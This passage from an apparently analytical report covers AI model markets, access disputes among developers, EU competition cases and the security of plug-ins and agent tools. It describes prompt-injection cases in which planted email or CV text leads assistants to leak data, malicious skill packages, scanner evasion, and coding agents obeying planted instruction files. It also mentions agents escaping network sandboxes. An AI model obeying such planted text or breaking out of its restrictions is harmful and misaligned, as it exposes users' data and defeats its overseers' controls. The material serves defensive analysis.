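Suppose instead that the developer can't charge $16, so it sells access to everyone at $10 and earns only $2 on each of the rival's customers. Excluding the rival is then profitable if more than a quarter of those customers move to the developer's own product, where each brings in $8. But if the price is low because other developers sell equally good models for $10, the rival can switch to one of those and keep its customers. The developer has more reason to exclude the rival when its model is hard to replace and something else keeps the price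 low, such as a public price list that also has to suit hospitals and banks.

A developer can also put pressure on a rival by cutting the price of its own product, without refusing access to the model. At a price of $15, the developer still earns $3 per customer, while a rival that pays $16 for the model loses $5. *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes a similar case in coding tools. Anthropic could sell Claude Code at prices that the coding company Cursor could not reasonably match, because Cursor in effect paid retail for models that Anthropic got wholesale.

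Low prices cost the developer money too. In the example, the developer's profit on each customer who moves from the rival to the $15 product falls from $8 to $3. The price cut makes sense if it attracts enough new customers, or if the developer expects to gain later from a weaker rival.

### When platform owners copy complements

*Competing with Complementors* (Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, 2018) examines when Amazon starts selling products that independent sellers already offer on its site. The study followed more than 150,000 products for ten months, during which Amazon started selling about 3% of them. Amazon was more likely to do this if a product was popular and had good ratings, which suggests that it was seeking successful sellers' profits rather than trying to replace poor sellers. Customers paid less for shipping and bought more of the products, but small sellers seemed less willing to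 expand on Amazon afterwards.

The threat of competition from a platform owner can change what developers do before the owner releases a rival product. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied Android developers whose markets Google seemed likely to enter. These developers improved the threatened apps less and raised their prices, but put more effort into new and unaffected apps. Wen and Zhu point out that this may have reduced waste, because many of the threatened apps had similar features.

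If plug-in makers behave the same way, they will avoid features that OpenAI or Anthropic seems likely to build, such as general search or file editing, and work on tools that depend on their own data. A bicycle shop's plug-in, for example, is at little risk because OpenAI can't copy the shop's stock.

Coding assistants are more exposed to competition from model developers. Cursor came out in March 2023 and reached $500 million in annualised revenue in May 2025. It was already one of the best-known products built on Anthropic's models when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. This looks like Amazon's practice of choosing popular products to compete with, although Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Garfinkle that the tool had first proved useful inside Anthropic. By early 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion. Cursor's had also grown, to more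 than $2 billion in February, so the market was still large enough for both.

### Data, future rivalry and distrust

A developer might also prefer to sell directly for reasons the access-price example leaves out, such as user data. A coding product records which suggestions programmers accept, rewrite or delete, and its maker may be able to use those records to train a better model. A developer that only supplies the model receives the requests but may not see what the programmer did with the answers.

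A model developer's customers may become its competitors. Cursor has been training its own model, Composer, since 2025, partly to depend less on its suppliers. By March 2026, Composer had beaten Claude Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks. Kay reported in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork* that Cursor was also developing a general-purpose assistant to compete with Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

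The developer may also distrust the customer, who can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, can transfer some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that a coding product is an especially rich source of training data because it produces many worked examples of debugging, code review and tool use.

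These motives fit into the earlier calculation. Let *q* be the share of the rival's customers who would move to the developer's product, *v* the extra value of having a customer directly, and *h* the expected harm from supplying the rival, both in dollars per customer. Exclusion pays if

q · (8 + v) > 8 − h

With *v* = 2 and no expected harm (*h* = 0), at least 80% of the customers have to move for the developer to gain from exclusion. If the expected harm is $3, half is enough. If it is more than $8, exclusion pays even if nobody moves. A developer that fears distillation may therefore cut off a customer without expecting to win any of its users. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from an attempt to weaken a competitor, since the developer would do the same thing in both cases.

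### OpenAI, Cursor and Grok Build

Cursor lets programmers choose between models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In June 2026 its maker, Anysphere, agreed to sell itself to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, for $60 billion in shares, and the sale closed on 14 August. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk*, Cursor gave SpaceX a widely used coding tool with many paying professionals, which xAI lacked.

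On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and that it was giving the maximum notice, 76 days. Until then, it would not supply Cursor with any future models, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited two companies that now belong to SpaceX. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by using distillation to train its own models. OpenAI added that Astra's capabilities gave it a greater responsibility to make sure customers used the model as agreed. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said it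 could not rule out Astra reaching its "critical" level for cyberattacks.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had been one of OpenAI's first users and had trusted its platform to be "neutral infrastructure", while Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

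OpenAI's distrust had some basis in Musk's testimony, but nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the models. The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. IDC argues that it would have strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for the same models. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account. This would have helped OpenAI see who was using its models and enforce its terms, but it would not have fully prevented copying, because the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned.

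OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic, a French technology site. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and gives more developers and businesses access to Astra. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

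OpenAI says technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible, and that it contains stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Grok Build said it was committed to supporting models from several developers so customers could choose among them. Reuters reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI has not described the protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they would detect distillation or prevent another dispute.

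OpenAI also hasn't explained why it changed its mind. If the new protections work, they reduce *h* in the calculation above and make supplying a rival worthwhile again. But Clubic also relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. No public evidence confirms either guess.

### Anthropic's limits on Windsurf and on outside harnesses

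In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced the direct access to Claude of Windsurf, a coding company that competes with Cursor, because OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy it. Windsurf had less than five days' notice, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through in July, after Windsurf's customers had already lost access.

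In 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions with outside harnesses. A subscription costs a fixed amount each month and includes a usage allowance, while API customers pay for what they use. Some outside harnesses let people log in with their subscription instead of paying API prices. In January Anthropic blocked harnesses that did this by presenting themselves as Claude Code. In April subscriptions stopped covering use through OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and other outside harnesses. Subscribers could still use these harnesses with Claude if they paid separately.

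Anthropic said it had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools. This is plausible, because a fixed price works only if the average customer doesn't use too much. A $20 plan, for example, makes money on a subscriber who uses $8 of computing, but loses money on one whose outside harness runs through the night and uses $60. But a heavy user of Claude Code can cause the same problem, and a general usage limit would treat both alike. Charging extra only for outside harnesses also gives Claude Code a price advantage over them, whether or not that was the aim.

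| | What changed | Reason given | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic cut most direct access to Claude | It would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI | Use their own API keys |
| Outside harnesses, 2026 | Claude subscriptions stopped covering their use | Subscriptions were not designed for this kind of use | Pay separately for use |
| Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI announced a cutoff, then reversed it | Distrust of SpaceX | Use their own API keys |

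Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. A few hours after OpenAI's announcement in August, another Anthropic co-founder, Tom Brown, said the company would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. State of AI reports that Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from building competing products, which gave it broader grounds than OpenAI had. It also reports that Anthropic had cut off xAI engineers who were using Claude through Cursor that January.

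Anthropic did not explain why it stayed, but it had at least two commercial reasons. Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor. Anthropic also depended on computing capacity it rented from SpaceX, which gave it a good reason not to cut SpaceX off as a customer, even if its terms allowed it to. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) mentions similar agreements with Anthropic and Google, and TechCrunch put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month.

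### Whether an open protocol makes switching easier

MCP saves companies some of the work of changing models. Suppose a company has connected its assistant to 30 services through MCP servers. If it moves to another developer's assistant that also supports MCP, it can keep those servers instead of writing 30 new adapters.

The employees still have to sign in. If each of them connects every service separately, at two minutes per connection, that makes 6,000 sign-ins and 200 hours of work. An administrator may be able to do some of this centrally. The company also has to recreate its permissions, test its instructions with the new model, and perhaps give up past conversations and the old assistant's stored preferences. MCP doesn't transfer any of these. The new model may also use the same tools less well, since models can learn the conventions of particular harnesses in training.

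Supporting another assistant also takes the bicycle shop little technical work, but most of its customers may come from ChatGPT's recommendations. If OpenAI recommends a competitor first, the shop can't make up for that by offering its MCP server elsewhere unless its customers move too. Customers who have stored a card and a delivery address in one assistant also have to enter them again in another, and many won't do that to save a dollar on a bicycle pump.

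Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google court the makers of popular apps to have their models set as the default, because people who never open the model menu use the default. In a product such as Grok Build, a programmer can change models in a few seconds without moving any files or connections, which makes switching easier than MCP alone does. But SpaceX chooses which models the menu offers and which one is the default, and it now has its own model to promote.

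An open protocol therefore makes it much easier to move tools between assistants, but only slightly easier to move users. It helps most when the customer controls the accounts and the harness, as a large company may, and least when one company controls the assistant, sign-in, payment and the order in which tools appear.

### Competition cases

Model developers sometimes depend on platforms that other companies control. An assistant on a phone depends on the phone's operating system, and one inside a messaging service depends on that service's owner. Several competition cases concern access to such platforms, which no tool protocol can guarantee.

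On Android, Google's Gemini can use phone features that other assistants may not have access to. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services equally effective access to those features. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms without requiring the Commission to prove abuse first. Specification proceedings set out what a company must do, without finding that it has broken the law.

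The WhatsApp cases are about the exclusion of rival chatbots. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced terms barring companies from using its business service to offer general-purpose chatbots. A shop could still use AI to answer customers, but ChatGPT could no longer operate inside WhatsApp, where Meta AI remained available. Meta said that chatbots strained a system it had built for other purposes. Regulators suspected Meta of using its position in messaging to gain an advantage in AI.

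Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. The Commission opened its own case for the rest of the European Economic Area and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose similar temporary measures. The next month, Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a year for a fee. Because a high enough fee can exclude a rival as effectively as a ban, the dispute then resembled the access-price example.

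In the United States, xAI and its sister company X sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. xAI and X claim that Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out other chatbots and deprived them of the user requests they need to improve. They also accuse Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store. Apple and OpenAI deny breaking the law. This suit is separate from Musk's case over OpenAI's non-profit mission, which a jury rejected in 2026.

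| Case | Legal basis | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and Google, on Android | Digital Markets Act, Article 6(7) | Specification proceedings opened January 2026, with a six-month timetable |
| Italian authority and Meta, on WhatsApp | EU ban on abuse of dominance (Article 102) | Investigation opened July 2025; temporary order December 2025 |
| European Commission and Meta, on WhatsApp | Article 102 and the equivalent rule for the European Economic Area | Investigation opened December 2025; objections supporting temporary measures February 2026 |
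| xAI and X against Apple and OpenAI | Sherman Act, sections 1 and 2, and Texas law | Filed August 2025; judge refused to dismiss it in autumn 2025 |

None of these steps is a final ruling that a company broke the law. A temporary order requires only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious harm if the authority waits. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a claim, it means the claim could succeed if the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

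The cases also don't settle whether a model developer must supply a company such as Cursor. The European cases concern established platforms with very large numbers of users. Cursor could offer several other leading models, and OpenAI's models accounted for a small share of its traffic, so it would be hard to argue that Cursor needed them to compete.

### What users gain and lose

Users benefit from low prices while developers compete for their business. Claude Code's subscribers pay less than Cursor could reasonably charge for similar use. A developer that makes both the model and the harness can also tune them to work well together. The low prices may not last. One of Cursor's investors described its business to Garfinkle as "burning $1 to make 90 cents", and if independent products close or are sold to larger companies, the remaining developers will have less reason to keep prices down.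 For now, several developers sell strong coding models, which limits how much any one of them can charge.

Independent products give users more models to choose from, and having more harnesses available helps them find one that suits their work. OpenAI's plan would have reduced the choice of models in Cursor, though programmers could still have used their own API keys. They would then have had to manage a second bill, and IDC points out that keys don't reproduce the way the product selects and routes models. The December agreement restored the choice of models and added Astra.

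Whether a product keeps its access to a model depends on contracts that its users never see. Windsurf's customers had less than five days to adjust, while Cursor's had 76 days, which were later extended. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers with two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that these rules protect customers who want to switch, but not those whose provider stops serving them. It is also unclear whether the rules cover model access through an API.

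A business can protect itself to some extent by asking its software suppliers which models they have under contract, how much notice they would get before losing access, and whether a change of ownership would end the agreement. It can also test a second model in advance. A programmer who loses one model mid-project can then switch to the other, although it may need different instructions and make different mistakes.

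## Safety risks when third parties supply the tools

A plug-in can also do harm while it appears to work normally. Suppose the bicycle shop in Leeds gives an assistant an invoicing plug-in, its order records and an email account. The invoicing company might copy customers' addresses to sell them, or accidentally leave them on an unprotected server. A customer's email might contain a sentence that the model mistakes for an instruction from the shop, a problem called prompt injection. Even if the order records and the email account both work as intended, together they let the assistant send one customer's address to another. No single defence covers all these risks, since inspecting the invoicing plug-in's code would not stop a misleading email.

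### Malicious skill packages

The damage a bad plug-in can do depends partly on where it runs. A tool on a remote server receives only what the assistant sends it, but the scripts in a skill package usually run on the user's own computer with all of the user's permissions. A package advertised as a calculator can therefore also read saved passwords.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) is an early study of these risks in 268 plug-ins from ChatGPT's first plug-in store. The researchers compared the plug-ins' manifests and lists of accepted requests with a catalogue of possible attacks, then installed the plug-ins that looked risky. Many plug-ins could harm users, but the researchers did not assume bad intent, because a bug or a vaguely worded description can create the same risk. OpenAI required plug-ins to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data. The researchers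 considered OpenAI's rules insufficient and cited signs that the company did not fully enforce them.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted malicious skill packages. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 packages from two community directories, and automated checks flagged 4,287 for suspicious code or instructions. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords to see whether any package would try to send the passwords out. Of the 762 that triggered an alarm, two reviewers independently confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. The directories later removed all 157.

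This method rarely flags a harmless package. On a test set of 300 packages with known labels, 99.6% of the packages it flagged were malicious. It more often misses malicious packages, partly because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, about 80 more packages were malicious, which would raise the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that never fired during the test. If some of those would have done harm, the true rate is higher still.

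The best-known attack took place on ClawHub, the public directory of skill packages for OpenClaw. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there without verifying their identity. On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi Security disclosed that its audit had found 341 malicious packages among the directory's 2,857, or about 12% (*ASTELD*, 2026). *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign. Four days later, a second security team had raised the total to at least 1,184, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The packages stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency data, and the attackers inflated downloads and ratings to make them look popular.

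*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a larger academic check of the same directory. The researchers analysed 66,157 packages, selected 2,473 candidates, ran them and reviewed the evidence by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the packages analysed. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious packages. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the directory's records, and all 23 had a warning label.

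A few prolific publishers therefore strongly affected all of these counts. In Liu and colleagues' data, one attacker produced 54% of the confirmed cases. The percentages are a poor guide to the number of attackers. They also don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious package, which depends on how often people download each one.

### Why scanners give such different figures

Automated scanners flag far more threats than these confirmed cases. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) compares two scanners that ClawHub uses, and the table lists its figures with the others.

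| Source | Packages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two community directories | Harmful behaviour in a container, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 from ClawHub | Code analysis, a test run and manual review | 0.95% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 from ClawHub | The company's own audit | 12% |
| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* | About 84,000 from ClawHub, for each scanner | A high-risk finding by one scanner | 28.0% and 50.4% |

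A scanner may flag something that a useful package has to do. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of ClawHub packages for signs of sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the internet, and found at least one such sign in 85% of the packages they could read.

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious packages are rare. If a share *π* of packages is malicious, and the scanner flags a share *s* of the malicious ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of its warnings that are right is

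π · s / (π · s + (1 − π) · f)

If a directory has 100,000 packages, 1,000 of them malicious, a scanner that detects 60% of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will flag 600 malicious packages and 9,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 6% of its warnings will be correct.

Different scanners also often flag different packages. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 packages. All three flagged the same package in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged packages had a warning from just one scanner. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

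Xiong and Zhang compared a similar set of scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 packages without seeing the scanners' results, and marked any that a person ought to look at, a broader category than malicious packages. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the marked packages. The reviewers would still have marked an estimated 24% of the packages that no scanner flagged. The 180 packages came from only 276 for which the researchers had an exact copy of the listed version, so the rates may not hold for the whole directory.

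Passing several scanners is weak evidence that a package is safe. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test package past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that by AIR's own count it reached 26,000 agents. In November 2026 AIR also counted 487 public repositories that contained a new piece of malware, many of them copies of well-known skill packages. One infected package had passed three automated checks, according to *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* on the Dutch site ID.nl.

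### Careless MCP servers

Audits of MCP servers have mostly found carelessness. A fault in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management company, exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations, according to *MCPHunt* (2026).

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of the scanned servers. Kraishan then checked 294 findings of all kinds by hand, and only 56% were real. Correcting each category for its false alarms lowers the estimate to about 7.6%. The correction is largest for faults that let an outsider run commands on the server, which fall from 1.06% to 0.18%. Most of the remaining problems are settings that leave a server open to anyone on the network.

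Kraishan found no tool descriptions with easily recognizable hidden instructions to the model, though a pattern-based scanner can't detect well-disguised ones. The security company Ox Security reports prompt injection or poisoned descriptions in 22% of flagged MCP servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The two results are compatible because Ox's figure covers only servers that had already been flagged.

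Other researchers contacted live servers instead of reading code. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers about 7,973 servers, of which 40.55% offered their tools without any login. The study also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way to give one service limited access to an account on another, and found at least one flaw in each. Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 for *Exposed by Design* and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, but some may have used another kind of login, such as an access key, and others may not need a login because they only provide information such as weather reports.

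*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified only 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue by February 2026. One independent researcher found almost three times as many in a month, which suggests that many go unrecorded.

### Prompt injection

A language model might treat the title of a meeting as a command, which an ordinary calendar program never does. This can happen because the model's context contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the results of tools, all as text. The harness can label the source of each piece of text, and developers train models to put the user's request above anything on a web page, but the model still has to use judgement to apply that distinction each time.

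Suppose a customer emails a bicycle shop about a refund and adds a line telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten orders. An employee would see that a customer has no authority to give that instruction. A model that doesn't recognize this may forward the orders from the shop's own email account. An audit of the email tool would find nothing wrong, because the tool isn't malicious and delivered the message correctly.

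The distinction is less clear with skill packages, because the model is supposed to follow their instructions. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues labelled in malicious packages, 84% were in the written instructions and only 8.5% were in scripts. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss most of these problems.

In tests by the company Forever Security, OpenAI's Codex obeyed a planted file of instructions in more than 90% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Code obeyed one in about 50%, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The two files had different contents and aims, so the rates are not a fair comparison of the assistants' safety. The rates are also for attacks that the researchers had already found to work, and they give little indication of how often users encounter such files.

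Even a low rate of obedience can be too high if attackers can keep trying. If a model obeys one hostile email in 200, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 such emails succeeds is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

### Sound tools that become dangerous together

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) identifies three abilities that an attacker can combine to steal data: taking in text from outside, reading private data, and sending data out. The bicycle shop's assistant has all three, since it reads customers' emails, sees the order records and writes replies. Removing any one would block the theft in the refund example.

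MCP gives each server its own connection, but the model can include one server's result in a request to another. For instance, *Trivial Trojans* (2025) points out that a weather server that can't query a bank itself can return text that causes the assistant to do so.

Data can also leak without an attacker. *MCPHunt* tested five models on 147 tasks and found that passwords and access keys crossed from one system to another while the models were doing what the user had asked. For example, if an employee asks an assistant to copy setup notes containing a password to a shared project page, everyone with access to the page can then see the password. Every step looks legitimate, so a monitor has to follow the data across several calls to notice the problem, as *MCP-38* (2026) explains.

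If a directory's reviewers check plug-ins one at a time, they can't check how the plug-ins work together. Ten plug-ins need ten reviews, but they form 2^10 − 10 − 1 = 1,013 combinations of two or more. Reviewers can narrow this down by checking only the routes that could carry private data outside. If six of the plug-ins read private data and the other four can send it out, there are 24 such routes. But the reviewers don't know which ten plug-ins a particular user will install.

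### Defences and what they miss

OpenClaw began reviewing packages before listing them after the attack on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub compares each new package with VirusTotal's records of known malware, and a language model summarises what the package does. ClawHub then approves packages that look benign, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw warns that scanning will not catch everything, especially when harmful instructions are written in ordinary language.

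A review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers and found that 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. About 4% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these changes were probably routine, but the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool starts to do something else. The maker of a remote server can also change its code without publishing anything. An application can protect its users somewhat by remembering a server's address and asking for consent again if the address changes.

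A publisher's digital signature shows which key signed a file and whether anyone has altered the file since. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest. If ClawHub had tied accounts to verified identities, it would have been harder for twelve accounts to pose as ordinary newcomers. But attackers can take over a trusted publisher's account. The malware that AIR counted in November was also in 20 repositories belonging to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) shows that signed tools can also leak data through combinations of parts that are harmless alone.

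Narrow permissions limit the damage whatever the cause. The invoicing plug-in could have access to order totals but not to email, so neither a dishonest maker nor a hostile message could use it to read the shop's correspondence. Permissions can't prevent misuse of access that the job requires. The shop's assistant has to read orders and send email to answer customers, and that access is enough to leak an address.

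User confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the model takes it. According to *Trivial Trojans*, in July 2025 MCP's documentation recommended confirmation but the protocol did not enforce it. A question such as "Send this email to the supplier?" won't protect a list of customers in the email unless the user can see that the list is there. If the assistant asks 100 times a day, people will start to approve requests without reading them. Asking only about messages to new recipients or about private data would make each question more useful, but the harness would then have to recognise private data.

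A harness can isolate data from tools by running a plug-in's scripts in a sandbox without access to the user's other files, or by reading strangers' emails in a separate session without order records. Some research systems, such as CaMeL and FIDES, instead label each piece of data and check whether it may go to a given destination. The labels have to follow the data through every tool, because a tool can return something it received earlier in a different form. Strict isolation also blocks useful work, such as answering a refund request, which requires both the email and the order. Sandboxes can also fail. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes how OpenAI's own agents escaped network restrictions in July 2026.

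MCP's July 2026 release strengthened authorisation, the step in which a user or employer grants access to a service. An application must now check which login service issued a response, so that attackers can't make it confuse two services. According to McCaffrey, an organisation can also decide centrally which MCP servers its staff may use. These changes help keep intruders out, but a properly authorised email server will still deliver the customer's hostile message.

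### Testing a model before its later tools exist

A developer tests a model before release, but users may connect it to tools that appear months later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure of how much such additions matter. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training computation to get the same improvement without the addition. If *C* is the computation used to train the model and *P* is performance on a task, the gain *g* satisfies

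P_with tool(C) = P_without tool(g · C)

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of chemistry problems alone and 55% with a search tool. If a model without the tool would need five times as much training computation to solve 55%, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published improvements of several kinds, including tools, prompting methods and harnesses. Most raised benchmark performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Adding them was cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training. These are estimates from 2023, and the researchers ran no experiments of their own. The gain from a harness varies so much between models and tasks that the old figures can't simply be applied to a model from 2026. The measure also doesn't work for tools that supply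 private or recent information, such as a shop's current stock, because extra training can't replace that information.

The idea is still useful for setting a safety margin. Suppose tests suggest that a model would need four times its training computation to become dangerously good at some task. A later tool with a gain of 5 on that task would push the model past the limit without any change to its weights. The developer therefore needs a margin larger than any gain likely to appear before the next test. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 addressed this partly by calling for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated, even without a larger training run.

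Developers can't test a model with every future plug-in, but they can test it with strong general tools, such as a command line, a browser and a code interpreter, which can do the work of many specialised ones. They also need a good harness, because a safety test in a weak one could underestimate a model's abilities as badly as the Standard harness did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. General tools are a poor substitute for plug-ins that give the model access to something new, such as laboratory equipment or a company's internal records. Davidson and colleagues add that many different people and companies can make such improvements, so rules that bind only the model's developer won't cover all of them.

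### Who answers for the combined system in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation to companies that build on the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company that turns a model into a product is the provider of an AI system, and an organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. The Act has few rules aimed directly at plug-in makers.

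The July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks providers of models with systemic risk to test them with tools and harnesses like those they expect customers to use, and to update their risk report if access to additional tools materially changes what the model can do. But the chapter is about large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and most harm from plug-ins is on a smaller scale.

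Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon buys a general-purpose assistant, adds an outside plug-in that reads applicants' CVs, connects its email account, and uses the system to rank candidates. One CV contains an instruction addressed to AI systems. Although the plug-in and the email tool both work as designed, the assistant follows the instruction and emails 300 other applicants' CVs to a stranger.

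| Party | Duties under the AI Act | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Documentation, and control of systemic risks for the most capable models | A leak of 300 CVs is unlikely to count as a systemic risk |
| Plug-in maker | A written agreement to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and access it needs, with an exception for free and open-source tools | Limited, because the plug-in had no fault of its own |
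| Recruitment agency | Human oversight and monitoring as a deployer, and possibly a provider's duties too | Probably the main responsible party |

The agency's legal duties depend on what the seller intended the assistant for. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act. If the seller offered the assistant only for general office work, the agency has changed its purpose and will take on the duties of a provider once the rules for high-risk systems apply. It would then have to assess the risks of the whole system and protect it against manipulation by outsiders, including prompt injection. If the seller had marketed the assistant for recruitment, the seller would have those duties and the agency would be only a deployer.

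Applicants can claim damages from the agency for a leak under EU data protection law, but not under the AI Act. The agency may then try to recover money from its suppliers under their contracts. Because the agency decides why and how to use the CVs, it must keep them secure and must normally report a leak to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it. New EU product liability rules cover software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, but they mainly compensate people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so they would be little help after a leak.

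If the plug-in's maker had copied the CVs deliberately, the maker would bear most of the blame, but the agency might never find someone who had published the plug-in from a week-old account. If the agency had used the assistant only to arrange interviews, it would still have to protect the applicants' data. But the high-risk rules would probably not apply, and nothing in the AI Act would then require anyone to test that combination of model, plug-in and email account before using it.

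## Whether keeping the core closed makes it safer

If the assistant's developer had allowed no outside plug-ins, the recruitment agency in Lyon could not have combined an outside CV reader with its email account. A developer that keeps both the model and its tools to itself knows every component. It can watch how people use the system, withdraw a feature that proves dangerous, and reserve the riskiest abilities for people it has vetted.

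"Closed" can mean that a model's weights are private or that it doesn't allow outside tools, and these are separate decisions. Most of the case for control depends on keeping the weights private.

### Structured access

The standard argument for keeping weights private comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that publishes the file can't take it back, and anyone who has it can pass it on or retrain it to remove its restrictions. If the developer keeps the file and accepts requests over the internet, people can use the tool without having the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms.

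Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can train the model to refuse some requests, or check customers' identities and monitor what they do. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits, for example by retraining the model or training a new one on its answers.

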